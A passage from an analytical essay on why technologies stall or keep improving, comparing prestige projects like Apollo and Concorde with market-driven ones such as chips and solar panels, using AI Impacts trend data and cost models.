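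Here L is the lifespan in years, t is the launch year and S is NASA's average annual budget over several years, adjusted for inflation. The constants β₁ and β₂ measure the effects of launch year and budget. Tsai and colleagues estimated β₁ at 0.089 and β₂ at 0.94, leaving out the two Voyager probes, which were still working.

The first figure implies that lifespans double about every 11 years if the budget stays constant. The second implies that a 10% larger budget is associated with lifespans about 9% longer. If the budget were permanently halved, the time trend would take between 10 and 11 years to bring lifespans back to their original length. Including the Voyagers gave a similar result, and the model fitted better than one that used time alone.

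Tsai and colleagues conclude that government funding significantly affects how long spacecraft last. That seems plausible, but their evidence is weak. They had at most 41 yearly data points, and their model explained only about 38% of the variation. They also tried averaging the budget over 20 different periods, from one year to 20 years, and kept the one that fitted best. Selecting the best fit this way overstates the result's statistical significance, which was already fairly modest (p = 0.029).

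NASA's budget is also a poor measure of what it spent on these craft, because about three-fifths of the money went to Apollo and related projects during the Moon programme. NASA may also have asked for longer-lasting spacecraft when it planned missions to more distant planets, whatever its budget. To test whether more money made spacecraft last longer, researchers would need data on spending for each mission and on cuts unrelated to how well earlier spacecraft had performed.

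### A wider sample of American programmes

Apollo and Concorde are famous partly because they ended so abruptly, so it helps to look at less famous cases. An early study, Eads and Nelson's *Governmental Support of Advanced Civilian Technology* (1971), examined the American supersonic airliner and nuclear power reactors. It argued that governments should pay for research and experimental prototypes but leave the choice of a commercial design to companies that risk their own money.

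Cohen and Noll studied six federal programmes with commercial goals in *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991). They judged four to be failures: the supersonic airliner, the Space Shuttle, a breeder reactor and a scheme to make synthetic fuel from coal. The communications satellite programme succeeded and was worth the cost, and the solar cell programme made good progress. But the government ended the satellite programme and cut the solar one severely.

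The reactor and the synthetic fuel scheme were intended mainly to improve energy security, and they failed too, so prestige can't be the only problem. Cohen and Noll blame politics more generally. Once a project employs many people in many parts of the country, politicians have a reason to protect it even if its prospects are poor, while a small research programme that is going well has few defenders. State funding can therefore last too long or stop too soon. It doesn't depend much on whether the technology is improving, whereas a company whose products stop improving may lose customers to a competitor.

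Six programmes are too few to estimate a failure rate, and Cohen and Noll chose them already knowing how most had turned out. Because they included only programmes with commercial goals, their sample is better evidence of how well governments develop commercial products than of how prestige programmes turn out in general.

### Motive, money or physics?

Apollo ended directly because of a lack of money, and the prestige motive helps explain why its funding fell. Once the Americans had won the race, there was much less to gain from a seventh landing. But NASA's budget began to fall three years before the first landing, while the government was also paying for the Vietnam War and new social programmes. A lunar programme with another purpose might have lost funding too. Apollo's history fits the claim that prestige funding tends not to last, but it can't show that the prestige motive was the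 decisive reason for the cuts.

Cost and noise explain the failure of supersonic travel more convincingly than prestige does. Airlines with plenty of passengers chose not to buy faster aircraft, and private companies have not done better in the more than twenty years since Concorde retired. If prestige had been the problem, removing it should have helped. The FAA's new rule, if it takes effect, will provide a partial test by letting supersonic airliners fly over land. If they still don't find buyers, the old ban can't have been the main obstacle.

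Launch costs fell when the government changed how it bought rockets, even though the physics stayed the same. This suggests competition and fixed prices matter, but SpaceX also had better computers and materials than the Shuttle's designers, and a founder willing to lose a fortune on rockets. One company's success isn't enough to show how much each of these mattered.

Prestige programmes may also seem to stall while the underlying technology is still improving. Suppose the performance customers can afford grows by 3% a year, and a government pays for a machine with four times the performance of anything they would buy. Customers will need about 47 years to catch up. Until then nobody will build a better machine, so a graph of the best performance will show a sudden jump followed by a long plateau. The government will have reached that performance decades early, at great expense, without slowing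 the underlying progress.

Something like this may have happened with both Apollo and Concorde. If so, the plateau afterwards is weak evidence that prestige programmes are bad for progress, but it is still a good reason not to extrapolate from the rapid progress that came before. A forecaster in 1969 who assumed that progress would continue at the pace set between Kennedy's speech and the first Moon landing would have been badly wrong in expecting people on Mars within a couple of decades.

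### What Apollo did for computer chips

Defenders of prestige programmes reasonably reply that such a programme can buy a new technology when it is still too expensive for anyone else, and so help create a market that lasts long after the programme ends. Their best example is the integrated circuit, which people also usually cite as the great success of market pull.

The computer that guided Apollo's spacecraft used thousands of chips of a single simple design. NASA needed it to be small and extremely reliable, and cared much less about the price. According to *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971), by the economist John Tilton, military and space programmes bought all the integrated circuits that American companies made in 1962. Their share fell to 85% in 1964 and 37% in 1968, as private customers took over most of the market. The average price of a chip fell from $50 to $2.33 between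 1962 and 1968.

Apollo's share of the credit is less certain. By a popular estimate, it was using 60% of American chip output in mid-1963, but the whole industry sold only about $16 million worth of chips that year. The Minuteman II nuclear missile program soon became a larger buyer. Without Apollo, the air force would probably still have provided an early market, perhaps a few years later or on a smaller scale. The fall in price also coincided with rapid technical progress, so we can't assume that government orders caused the fall.

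Even so, the example weakens any simple contrast between chips and Moon rockets, because Apollo placed some of the first orders for chips, which went on to improve for decades. Chips survived the end of the programme because, unlike the Saturn V, they were useful to other people.

The ARPANET, the military research network that grew into the internet, was also an American government project of the Cold War. By the time Apollo ended, it had received less than a thousandth as much money. But the researchers who used it soon found it valuable for sending one another email, and it kept developing in response to what they wanted. It had no paying customers in those years, so it did not have market pull in the strict sense, but its users would have missed it if the government had switched it off.

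## How long have improvement trends lasted, with and without a market?

Testing whether prestige programmes usually stall sooner than other technologies requires histories of several kinds of technology, with the dates when each one stalled and recovered. A few examples such as Apollo and Concorde aren't enough. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts published a small collection of such histories, covering 11 measures of performance, from the fuel efficiency of farm tractors to the energy of particle accelerators.

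Its main author, Jeffrey Heninger, judged by eye where progress had stopped and started again. He found 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 21. The longest period of progress was 78 years and the longest plateau was 53. At least 14 of the 18 plateaus ended within the years the data cover.

### Sorting the histories by who paid

The grouping by funder in this table does not come from AI Impacts. The plateau lengths come directly from its collection of histories, and the lengths of the periods of progress follow from the dates between plateaus.

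| Main source of demand | Measures | Average period of progress | Average plateau | Share of years with progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Tractors, locomotives, steam power plants, optical fibre | 17 years (7 periods) | 11 years (6 plateaus) | 65% |
| Prestige | Crewed altitude, land speed, structure height | 14 years (6 periods) | 30 years (6 plateaus) | 32% |
| Science | Superconductors, particle accelerators, light intensity | 22 years (8 periods) | 18 years (5 plateaus) | 67% |
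| Public works | Bridge spans | 38 years (2 periods) | 45 years (1 plateau) | 63% |

The plateaus fit the popular explanation well. Prestige records stalled for nearly three times as long as technologies with a market, and they spent only about a third of the time improving.

But improvement lasted about as long in the market group as in the prestige group. The median period of progress was 12 years for the market group and 14 for the prestige group. The market group's average is higher than its median, at 17 years, largely because of locomotives, whose pulling power grew for 51 years. Technologies funded by science budgets improved for longer than either group. If customers made a difference in these cases, they mainly helped technologies recover sooner from stalls rather than preventing the stalls.

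### How much of the gap is real?

With so few cases, a single war could distort the averages. AI Impacts notes that several plateaus coincide with the Second World War, when governments moved researchers to other work. Six of the 18 plateaus were under way in 1944. Without them, the average plateau is 7.5 years for the market group and 34.5 years for the prestige group, so the war doesn't explain the gap, although only four plateaus remain in each group.

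A bigger problem is that three of the four market series end by 1970. The tractor and steam plant plateaus had not ended when the data stopped, and the locomotive series ends only about two years after its plateau. By contrast, AI Impacts followed the altitude record until 2023, long enough for its last plateau to reach 53 years. If the tractor and steam plant plateaus had both lasted until 2000, the market average would be 21 years instead of 11.

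The same three series also track the average machine, while most of the others track the best one in the world. An average can keep rising after the best machine stops improving. If new power plants stop getting more efficient, but companies replace one-fortieth of their plants each year, starting with the oldest, the average will keep rising for up to 40 years. A graph of the average may therefore show the plateau late or not at all.

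The series also come from two different sources. The tractor, locomotive and steam plant data are from Devendra Sahal's 1981 book *Patterns of Technological Innovation*. The other eight are from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which searched for abrupt jumps in technology, mostly in cases that looked likely to contain one. A measure that rises in big jumps often has long flat stretches between them. Every prestige and science series came from this search, but optical fibre was the only market series that did. The table may therefore reflect how researchers collected the data as much as who paid for the technology.

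In the same investigation, AI Impacts separated measures of a single feature, such as the size of a ship, from measures closer to what people want a product to do, such as how much cotton a worker can process in a day. Jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate appeared in 13 of the 16 trends for single features, but in only 2 of the 6 trends for how well products did their job. Progress may be steadier, and easier to predict, on the measures that users care about, but six trends are too few to be confident.

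Sorting the cases by funder is also debatable, especially for structure height. The tallest structures from 1954 to 1991 were all television or radio masts (World Economic Forum, 2019), even though the height record looks like a contest for prestige. Broadcasters had a practical reason to build high, because a taller mast reaches more distant viewers and leaves fewer areas in the shadow of buildings (TV Technology, *KVLY-TV Tower Loses Status as Tallest Supported Structure*).

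The 46-year plateau in structure height began in 1963 with one of these masts, the 628.8-metre KVLY-TV tower in North Dakota. Regulations now prevent anyone from building a taller one in the United States, according to BGR's *The Tallest Broadcast Tower In America Is An Unbreakable Record*. The plateau ended with the Burj Khalifa, an 828-metre skyscraper in Dubai. A prestige building therefore broke a record set by a useful structure, which is roughly the opposite of what the popular explanation predicts. But the Burj Khalifa also had a commercial purpose, since such towers help developers sell the property around them, according to Unique Homes.

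Bridges are also hard to classify, because public authorities often pay for them but drivers use them every day. Moving both structure height and bridges to the market group raises its average plateau to 19.5 years, compared with 26 years for the remaining prestige records, and narrows the gap to 6.5 years.

### Altitude and airspeed

The manned altitude record shows that prestige can drive rapid progress, but that little may follow. Balloons and aircraft doubled the record from 11 km in 1923 to 22 km in 1935, and then nobody broke it until 1951, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022). Experimental rocket aircraft took it from 24 km to 51 km over the next ten years. In April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin reached 327 km. The record was 1,369 km in 1966, and Apollo 8 raised it about 276-fold when it flew to the Moon two years later.

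Artemis II narrowly broke the record in April 2026, so the plateau that began in 1970 has technically ended. But by NASA's figures, the gain over Apollo 13 averages only about 0.03% a year, compared with about 8% a year for the rocket aircraft of the 1950s. Heninger looked for changes visible in a graph, and this one would be too small to see.

Apollo 13 set its distance record unintentionally. After an oxygen tank exploded, NASA sent the crew around the Moon to bring them home as soon as possible, and apparently nobody noticed the record until decades later (Scientific American, *NASA’s Artemis II astronauts are officially farther from Earth than any human*). Any flight around the Moon goes roughly this far, so astronauts would have to travel well beyond the Moon to meaningfully end the plateau, and the next two Artemis missions won't do that.

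Airspeed is not among the 11 series, but its history is similar. The official record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, beat it by 19 years' worth of progress at that rate. From then until 1965 the record rose by 129 mph a year, as AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* shows. The data end in 1976, when an American spy plane, the SR-71, set a record that nobody seems to have beaten in the 50 years since. If the pace of 1956 to 1965 had continued, the record would now be almost 8,000 mph higher than in 1965.

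It's hard to say which group this record belongs in. Air forces bought fast aircraft because speed was useful in combat, but a flight to set an official record is partly for show. Either way, the record stopped rising even though air forces had plenty of money and a practical use for speed.

The Egyptian pyramids, a much older prestige project, had an even longer plateau. Builders raised the height record from 62.5 to 146.5 metres with five pyramids in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). But Grace also describes a commercial project that had a long plateau. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship for carrying passengers to the Far East, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its owners never filled its holds, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. Private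 investors can also build something far beyond what customers will pay for, and the record then stands until demand catches up.

### Particle accelerators

Particle accelerators are the strongest counterexample to the claim that lasting progress needs a market. They smash high-speed particles into each other or into a target so that physicists can study what comes out, and nobody buys the collisions. In the 1930s Ernest Lawrence built a machine 32 cm across that accelerated protons to 1.22 million electronvolts. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, is 9 km across and reaches 6.5 trillion electronvolts, about five million times as much, according to *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (2018).

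Progress came through a series of new designs. One of the most important was to make two beams collide head-on. When a beam hits a stationary target, most of its energy goes into pushing the debris forward, and little is left for making new particles. For protons at very high energies, the beam energy that a stationary target would require is about

E = C²/(2m)

Here C is the energy available in the collision and m is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, 0.938 billion electronvolts (GeV). The LHC's two beams of 6,500 GeV each provide 13,000 GeV. Matching that with a stationary target would take a single beam of about 90 million GeV, nearly 14,000 times the energy of either LHC beam.

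Physicists often compare accelerators by this equivalent energy, E. It grew about 33-fold per decade for six decades, or 42% a year, according to *High Energy Colliders*, a review from before the LHC opened. E depends on the square of C, the energy available in collisions, so C grew more slowly. Its growth of about 19% a year is still very fast for a technology without customers.

The cost per GeV of collision energy also fell. *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* compares the Proton Synchrotron of 1959 with the LHC, which began operating in 2008. After inflation, the cost fell from 60 million Swiss francs per GeV to 0.3 million, or by about 10% a year. Solar panels, which have an enormous market, have become about 12% cheaper each year. Two machines give only a rough trend, but they show that state laboratories can reduce costs substantially over half a century.

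In the AI Impacts collection, growth in accelerator energy slowed for 5 years from 1935 and for 20 years from 1960 but never stopped, so two of the science plateaus in the table above were really slowdowns. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) looked for jumps and found none worth more than ten years of earlier progress, so by that standard accelerators improved predictably as well as persistently.

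*Considerations On Energy Frontier Colliders After LHC* (2017) reports that growth in collision energy had slowed drastically since the early 1990s, and *Ultimate Limits of Future Colliders* (2022) also describes a noticeable slowdown. Rising cost may be why. If energy grows by 19% a year while the cost per unit of energy falls by 10%, the price of the most powerful machine rises by about 7% a year and doubles roughly every decade. The LHC cost about $10 billion, which the 2017 paper treats as a guide to what the world can afford. On the old trend, a machine built twenty years later would cost nearly $40 billion.

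Science funders, like customers, can decide that the next improvement costs too much, or they can pay for a different kind of improvement. Some newer colliders that use electrons run at lower energies than their predecessors because physicists wanted to study rare processes in detail. Luminosity, which measures how many collisions a machine can produce, rose more than a millionfold over 50 years, according to *High-energy Particle Colliders* (2014).

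National rivalry probably helped pay for these accelerators, but unlike Apollo, they had no single goal whose achievement would end the race. Each machine left physicists with questions that a more powerful one might answer, so they kept asking for another. Progress seems to have depended on someone continuing to want improvement, whether or not they were customers.

Other fields of physics also improved without a market, but less predictably. The first superconductor, discovered in 1911, worked only below 4.2 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). Physicists later thought that theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvins. Then in 1986 researchers found an unexpected family of ceramic superconductors, and by 1988 the record temperature was about 125 kelvins. It stayed near that level for 27 years. The records from 1911 to 1986 would have been a poor guide to either the jump or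 the plateau.

### Why progress comes in steps

Optical fibre, which has many paying customers, progressed much as accelerators did. Engineers measure a fibre link's performance by multiplying the data it carries per second by the distance the signal travels before it needs boosting. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, also by Heninger, explains that the long-term trend combines several S-curves, one for each generation of the technology. Most new generations needed one important change. The fourth needed three changes to work together, so progress paused for about five years from 1985, then sped up until it returned to the trend.

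Someone looking at only one generation could easily have thought the whole technology was near its limit. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* cites a similar case from chipmaking, a 1995 study by Henderson of optical lithography (the use of light to print circuits on chips), in which an apparent flattening turned out to be temporary.

Commercial products often improve in steps. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) tracked 29 measures, such as the speed of memory chips, using about 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. They counted a large advance whenever the near-best value on sale improved by more than about 26% over the previous year with enough data. About 78% of the bursts of progress lasted only one year. In the three years beginning with a large advance, an average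 of 79% of the total gain came in the first year.

M'Hamdi and Jeong then tested 204 measures to see whether market information would help forecast the next advance. Adding data on the range of products for sale and on competition between manufacturers to a model that used only the history of advances did not improve the forecasts. This counts against the idea that a lively market makes the timing of progress easier to predict. But catalogues do not show how many people bought each product, so M'Hamdi and Jeong could not test demand directly.

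Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, found similar bursts in nine fields, including superconductors, AI tasks and Formula 1 racing. They also found that the longer a field had gone without a record, the longer it was likely to wait for the next. In their model, people sometimes try a completely new design and otherwise refine the best existing one, a part at a time. One successful refinement makes it easier to find others, so records come in clusters. For waits that are short compared with a field's whole history, the chance that at least w more attempts will pass before the next record is about

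P = 1/(1 + w/Q)

where Q is the number of attempts since the last record. After 100 failed attempts, there is a 50% chance of going another 100 without a record and a 20% chance of going another 400. This is like Alexander's rule for trends, applied to stagnation.

The formula counts attempts instead of years, so demand could shorten plateaus by increasing the number of attempts made each year. Another 100 attempts would take one year if companies made 100 a year because customers would pay for a better product, but 20 years if a few enthusiasts made five a year. More attempts each year would also use up the potential of each design sooner, so a market could shorten the periods of progress as well as the plateaus. That would fit the AI Impacts data, in which the market group recovered faster but did not improve for longer at a stretch. Yin and Wang did not test this explanation, and the 11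 series are too few to confirm it.

### Does progress catch up after a pause?

If a technology could catch up quickly after a pause, losing its customers for a decade would have little long-term effect. Heninger looked for examples of such catch-up in several hundred graphs, using the Performance Curve Database and AI Impacts' study of abrupt progress. An example counted only if the pause had an outside cause, such as a war or a ban, and was followed by faster growth as the technology used improvements made elsewhere during the pause.

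Heninger found only one case that came close. The land speed record stopped rising in 1939, when industry turned to war production, and rose little until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, the record rose by 1.8 mph a year before the second jet car to set a record, in 1964, and by 164 mph a year from then until late 1965.

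Changes to the rules make this recovery look more sudden than it was. The American driver Craig Breedlove reached 407 mph in a jet car in 1963, but officials did not at first accept the record because the car had only three wheels and its engine did not drive them. In December 1964, the governing bodies agreed to recognise such vehicles. Even then, the record did not quite return to its pre-war trend, and another plateau began in 1970.

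Record-breaking cars depended on demand for another technology, as did the laboratory devices that benefited from chipmakers' tools. The cars used jet engines developed for air forces and airlines. The cars themselves cost at most tens of millions of dollars, far too little to pay for developing those engines.

The altitude record after the Second World War is a less clear case. The record rose by about 6% a year between 1923 and 1935. Rocket aircraft raised it by about 8% a year after 1951, but in early 1961 they were still far below the earlier trend. Gagarin then went far above that trend, but in a spacecraft launched by a rocket that Soviet engineers had adapted from a nuclear missile. His flight counts as catching up only if a spacecraft belongs on the same trend as an aeroplane.

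Heninger suggests several reasons why technologies rarely catch up after a pause. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors quickly move their money elsewhere, while skilled people leave more gradually and are harder to win back. A pause can also slow progress in the technology's inputs, if it was a main source of demand for them. These explanations are speculative, but they imply that a temporary loss of demand can do lasting damage. Steady customers may therefore help most by keeping a team together through years when little improves.

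## Why have some technologies in heavy demand stopped improving?

Steady demand may keep a team together while progress stalls, but it can't guarantee that progress will resume. People have bought coal continuously for about 150 years. According to Farmer and Lafond, its inflation-adjusted price has fluctuated by a factor of about three over that period with no long-run trend, and coal cost about as much in the mid-2010s as it did in 1890. Nuclear power and solar panels both came into practical use in the late 1950s. American nuclear electricity has since become two to three times more expensive, while the price of solar panels fell from about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956, in 2013 dollars ($256 at the time), to $0.82 in 2013. That is a drop by a factor of about 2,330, or an average of 13% a year.

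The amount of demand can't explain the difference, because for most of those years people bought far more coal and nuclear power than solar power. The comparison is rough, since coal is a fuel, the nuclear price is for finished electricity and the solar price is for equipment alone. Farmer and Lafond stress that they are not comparing the full cost of generating electricity. But these mismatches are far too small to explain the gap.

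### The price of fuel

Coal power did improve for a long time, even though coal didn't get cheaper. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, broke down the cost of American coal-fired electricity from 1882 to 2006. In simplified form, their formula is

cost = F/η + K + M

Here F is the price of coal delivered to the plant, per unit of energy the coal releases, and η is the share of that energy the plant turns into electricity. K is the cost of building the plant and M is the cost of running it, both per unit of electricity.

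McNerney and colleagues conclude that coal-fired electricity has a minimum cost that rises and falls with the price of coal. Suppose that coal containing one kilowatt-hour of energy costs 1 cent. The earliest plants were less than 3% efficient, so they burned more than 33 cents' worth of coal for each kilowatt-hour of electricity. A plant that is 33% efficient burns about 3 cents' worth. Even if that plant cost nothing to build and run apart from fuel, its electricity would still cost about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 6 cents if the price of coal doubled.

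One explanation for the lack of a trend in coal prices is that coal is traded as a commodity. If everyone knew that coal would be much cheaper next year, buyers would delay their purchases and owners would sell their stocks at once, so the price would fall today. This explains why the price is hard to predict, but it explains less convincingly why a century of better mining machinery did not bring the price down. Perhaps miners used up the most accessible coal first, and better machinery only offset the growing difficulty of reaching the rest.

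Solar panels need no fuel, so fuel doesn't set a minimum cost for their electricity. Nuclear plants need so little fuel that it can't be the main reason their electricity became more expensive.

### Physical limits and satisfied customers

The efficiency of American coal plants rose more than tenfold, then leveled off at 32% to 34% in about 1960, partly because of physical limits. A typical modern plant uses steam to turn a turbine, and the temperatures and pressures in this cycle would limit its efficiency to about 46% even if every part worked perfectly. Losses in the boiler, turbine and other equipment leave about 70% of that, or 32%. Hotter steam at higher pressure raises the limit, but each further increase improves efficiency less and requires tougher materials.

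Physics can't be the whole explanation, though, because some American plants reached 40% efficiency in the 1960s, and average efficiency in Europe and Japan kept rising while the American average stayed flat. McNerney and colleagues think the American average was probably a sensible compromise between the cost of fuel and the cost of a better plant.

If coal costs 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of energy, raising a plant's efficiency from 34% to 40% reduces the fuel cost of electricity from 2.9 cents to 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a saving of about 0.4 cents. If the more efficient plant adds 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour in construction costs, an electricity company will not want it. If the price of coal doubles, the saving rises to almost 0.9 cents and the company should buy the more efficient plant.

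Demand for a product can therefore be strong while demand for a better version of it is weak. American households wanted more and more electricity, but their power companies had little reason to pay for higher efficiency. Cegłowski made much the same point about jets that were already fast enough. If customers can buy a better version and choose not to, as happened with the 40% plants and with Concorde, that is one sign they are satisfied with what they have.

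Physical limits and satisfied customers are hard to separate as causes of stalled progress because one can lead to the other. As coal plants approached the limit of their design, gains shrank, so companies had less reason to develop the materials that might have raised the limit.

A physical limit on one measure also doesn't have to stop progress on another. The efficiency of silicon solar cells now barely rises, but panels keep getting cheaper.

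### Regulation

The cost of building an American coal plant fell from 1902 until 1970, rose until 1990 and then levelled off. McNerney and colleagues attribute the rise at least partly to pollution controls. Many power companies also switched to low-sulphur coal, which was more expensive and often had to be transported further. The equipment that cleans a plant's smoke also uses some of the plant's electricity.

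Coal plants were still improving after 1970, but by becoming cleaner, which voters cared about more than power companies did. A cost series shows this change as a decline in performance, even though people who live near a cleaner plant breathe better air. The plant's owner would probably not have paid for that voluntarily. The change resembles the shift from cheaper to more efficient air conditioners, except that the pressure came from the law instead of from customers.

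People often blame safety rules for the rising cost of nuclear power. A price series alone can't show whether they are right, because it combines the cost of extra safety with the cost of delays and poor management. Farmer and Lafond mention that expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

Changes in regulation can lower costs as well as raise them. The American government largely stopped setting railway freight rates in 1980, which probably made coal cheaper to deliver.

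### Designs whose parts constrain one another

Improvement can become steadily harder even when a technology has no fuel costs, faces no new rules and is not near a physical limit. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) shows why with a simple model of trial and error.

In the model, a product consists of many parts, each with its own cost. An engineer picks a part at random and tries a new version of it. The change also affects any parts that depend on that one, so the part and its dependents all get new, random costs. The engineer keeps the change only if these parts together cost less than before, and then tries again.

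Let d be the number of parts that each change affects, including the part the engineer picked. Suppose a part's new cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and that the affected parts now cost C in total. If C is no greater than 1, the chance that an attempt succeeds is

P = Cᵈ/d!

where d! is 1 if d is 1 and 6 if d is 3. The table shows how many attempts the engineer needs on average to find one improvement.

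| Present cost of each part | Each change affects one part | Each change affects three parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 attempts | 28 attempts |
| 0.10 | 10 attempts | 222 attempts |
| 0.05 | 20 attempts | 1,778 attempts |

Halving the cost of a technology's parts makes the next improvement twice as hard to find if the parts are independent, but eight times as hard if each change affects three parts. In the second case, a change gives all three parts new random costs, which must all be low at once.

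After many attempts, the cost of the whole product follows a version of Wright's law that counts attempts instead of units produced:

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

Here t is the number of attempts so far and γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part (γ is 1 in the table). Doubling the number of attempts halves the cost if d is 1, but cuts it by only about 20% if d is 3, which is also a typical cut per doubling in real experience curves.

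The formula implies that customers who spend the same amount every year will get less and less improvement for their money. Suppose they pay for the same number of attempts every year, and each change affects three parts. The product's cost in year 10 will not halve until year 80, because halving it takes eight times as many attempts in total. For the cost to keep falling by 10% a year, the total number of attempts has to grow by about 37% a year.

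In real products, some parts are much more interconnected than others. McNerney and colleagues find that the slowest-improving part eventually accounts for most of the cost and limits the progress of the whole product. The product improves in rare, large steps if there is only one such bottleneck, and more smoothly if several parts improve equally slowly. This is one possible reason, unrelated to who paid, why many of the records in the AI Impacts collection have long plateaus.

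Real engineers don't make changes at random, so they probably need fewer attempts than the model predicts. But some evidence suggests that entangled designs improve more slowly. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, searched about 100 of the most-cited patents in each of 27 fields for six words or word stems, such as "prevent" and "overcome". In a sample of patents they read, these words usually described a conflict between parts or an unwanted side effect. Fields whose patents used the words less often tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, and it stayed between 0.41 and 0.81 when they repeated the test on 20 random groups of 14 fields.

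The result supports the theory but does not prove it. A correlation of 0.56 leaves more than two-thirds of the variation between fields unexplained, and counting words is a crude way to measure how a machine works. Slow progress might also lead inventors to write more about a field's problems.

Aircraft patents used the words most often. Basnet and Magee cite an argument by Daniel Whitney, who compared machines that handle a lot of power with chips, which process information using very little. Designers of powerful machines have to match the parts carefully so that power passes efficiently between them, and deal with large side effects such as waste heat. To save weight and space, they often give one part several jobs, which makes that part harder to change. Chip designers can usually keep the parts of a circuit separate.

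Chips have another advantage. In the model in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, a field's improvement rate is

k = A·K/d

where K is the rate at which useful ideas accumulate across all of technology, d again measures how entangled the design is, and A measures how strongly performance responds to a change in size. If engineers make the features of a chip 10% smaller, the number of calculations it can do per second in a given volume rises by about 37%, because more transistors fit and each one switches faster. Making an engine 10% larger raises its power per litre by 10% at most. That difference alone would make chips improve at least three times as fast as engines, and they have actually improved about seven times as fast. This is only one comparison, but it supports Turner's suspicion that chips had easier physics than rockets as well as keener buyers.

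### What buyers of chips paid for

Chips had both these advantages and eager customers, and transistors quickly became cheaper. Flamm explains in *Measuring Moore's Law* (2021) that each new generation of manufacturing equipment made the smallest features on a chip about 30% smaller. A transistor then took up about half the area, since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49. The cost of processing a given area of silicon rose only slowly, so the cost of a transistor roughly halved with each generation. With a new generation every three years, it fell by about 21% a year. In the mid-1990s the industry moved to a two-year cycle, and the fall accelerated to almost 30% a year.

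Customers also got faster chips that needed less power. A company could run its existing software faster just by buying a new computer, so it had a good reason to replace a machine that still worked. Computers were the largest market for chips, and engineers used the cheaper computers to design the next chips.

Chipmakers did more than shrink transistors. They periodically moved to larger wafers, the discs of silicon on which they make many chips at once, and this offset the rising cost of each manufacturing step. They also added layers of wiring and began to build some components upwards instead of flat. The faster two-year cycle owed a lot to planning. Customers gave companies a reason to cooperate, but somebody still had to organise the work. An American research consortium sponsored a road map to make sure that the many technologies a new generation needed would be ready together.

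Until about 2003 or 2004, manufacturers made chips faster by raising the clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second. They stopped because the power that smaller transistors used was no longer falling in proportion to their size, and the chips became too hot to cool cheaply. Waste heat also makes other powerful machines hard to improve.

Manufacturers responded by putting several processors on each chip. This helps only if programmers can divide a task between them. If a tenth of the task has to run in sequence, even an unlimited number of processors can't make it more than ten times faster. Flamm measured how quickly Intel's desktop processors improved on two sets of standard tests, one for whole-number tasks and one for heavier mathematics.

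| Period | Whole-number tasks | Heavier mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 to 2000 | 58% a year | 64% a year |
| 2000 to 2004 | 33% a year | 34% a year |
| 2005 to 2016 | 17% a year | 25% a year |

Chip performance doubles in about 18 months when it grows 58% a year, but takes more than four years at 17%. Even 17% is much faster than most technologies improve, so chips had slowed down without reaching a plateau.

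Prices also began to fall more slowly. According to official American figures, the quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell by about 50% a year in the late 1990s, 11% a year from 2007 to 2011 and 3% a year from 2011 to early 2015. The statisticians published little about their methods and may have changed them, but memory chips showed a similar slowdown. The next increase in wafer size, which Intel had expected in about 2012, never came. The time between Intel's new generations grew from two years to almost five.

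Chipmakers disagreed about how much the decline in transistor costs had slowed. Intel told its shareholders in 2015 that its cost per transistor was still falling by about 22% a year up to 2014, while a Samsung executive said that Samsung's newest transistors cost more than those of the previous generation. Flamm compared several kinds of price data and concluded that the decline had slowed substantially.

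Progress can slow even when customers still want improvement, as happened with computer chips. Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom, which design chips and pay other companies to make them, all complained publicly that manufacturing costs were no longer falling as they used to. Nvidia and AMD skipped one manufacturing generation for their graphics chips and waited five years for the next. These companies badly wanted cheaper transistors and could pay for them, but manufacturers couldn't supply them at the old pace.

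### More researchers for each doubling

Long before the slowdown, chipmakers needed more and more researchers to keep up the pace. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculate that doubling the density of components on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This implies that research effort grew by 6% or 7% a year for almost half a century. They also found rising effort and falling research productivity in the other industries, products and companies they studied.

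If each researcher now contributes an eighteenth as much as before, the original workforce would need 36 years for a doubling that used to take two. This overstates the slowdown, because a smaller workforce would have used up the easier ideas more slowly. But it suggests that Moore's law would have slowed decades earlier if chip companies had not been able to keep hiring.

They could do so because sales kept growing. Suppose research spending has to grow by 7% a year to maintain the pace of improvement, while sales grow by only 3%. A company that begins by spending 5% of its sales on research will have to spend 10% after 18 years and 20% after 36. Customers may want better chips as much as ever, but eventually the company can't afford to develop them. If sales also grow by 7% a year, research stays at 5% of sales. This is a more demanding version of the feedback loop that Thompson and Spanuth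 described, because it requires sales, or some other source of money, to keep growing.

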